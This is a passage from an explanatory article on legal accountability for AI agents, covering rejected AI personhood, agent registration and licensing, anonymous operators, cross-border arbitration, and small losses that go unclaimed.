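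Some legislators have already rejected legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day be given the status of "electronic persons", but in 2020 it opposed giving AI systems legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Registering agents looks like the better place to start, because legal personhood would also need a register, along with a way to hold and seize an agent's money.

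Hadfield and Koh also suggest that governments might license agents for sensitive work such as law or finance, much as they license people. An agent might need special training and tests, or have to work on an approved platform. Like an identity credential, a licence would need renewing whenever the operator changed the model. They also ask whether an agent that accidentally breaks one contract should stay on a blacklist forever. Later clients could use a permanent record to avoid unreliable agents, but it could exclude an agent long after its operator had fixed the fault.

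### Harm that nobody pays for

Most of these rules can't be enforced against anonymous suppliers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners. A court can order a marketplace or payment company to identify a customer, but the order is useless if the company never checked who the customer was.

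Finding the operator may not be enough if the chain crosses borders. Suppose the pump firm is in Ohio, the translation company is in Singapore and the terminology agent's operator is in Brazil. Each contract may name a different country's law and courts. Arbitration is often more practical, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards. But arbitration generally binds only those who agreed to it, so the firm's agreement with the translation company wouldn't normally cover the terminology agent's operator.

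Borders also make it harder to stop a spreading failure. The Gradient Institute notes that no single operator can halt agents across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down legitimate trade in an emergency.

Many losses will be too small to justify a claim. If a supplier delivers 10,000 worthless jobs at $20 each, its clients lose $200,000, as much as the pump firm lost in the leak, but no client would pay a lawyer to recover $20. If one client in 50 complains and gets a refund, the supplier pays back $4,000 and keeps $196,000.

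A class action could combine the claims, but many US contracts require each customer to arbitrate alone. A regulator could act for all the clients at once if it noticed the pattern and had authority over the supplier. Agents could also make complaints easier, since the pump firm's agent could file a $20 claim in seconds. But dishonest clients could file just as quickly, and somebody would have to pay to sort the false claims from the real ones.
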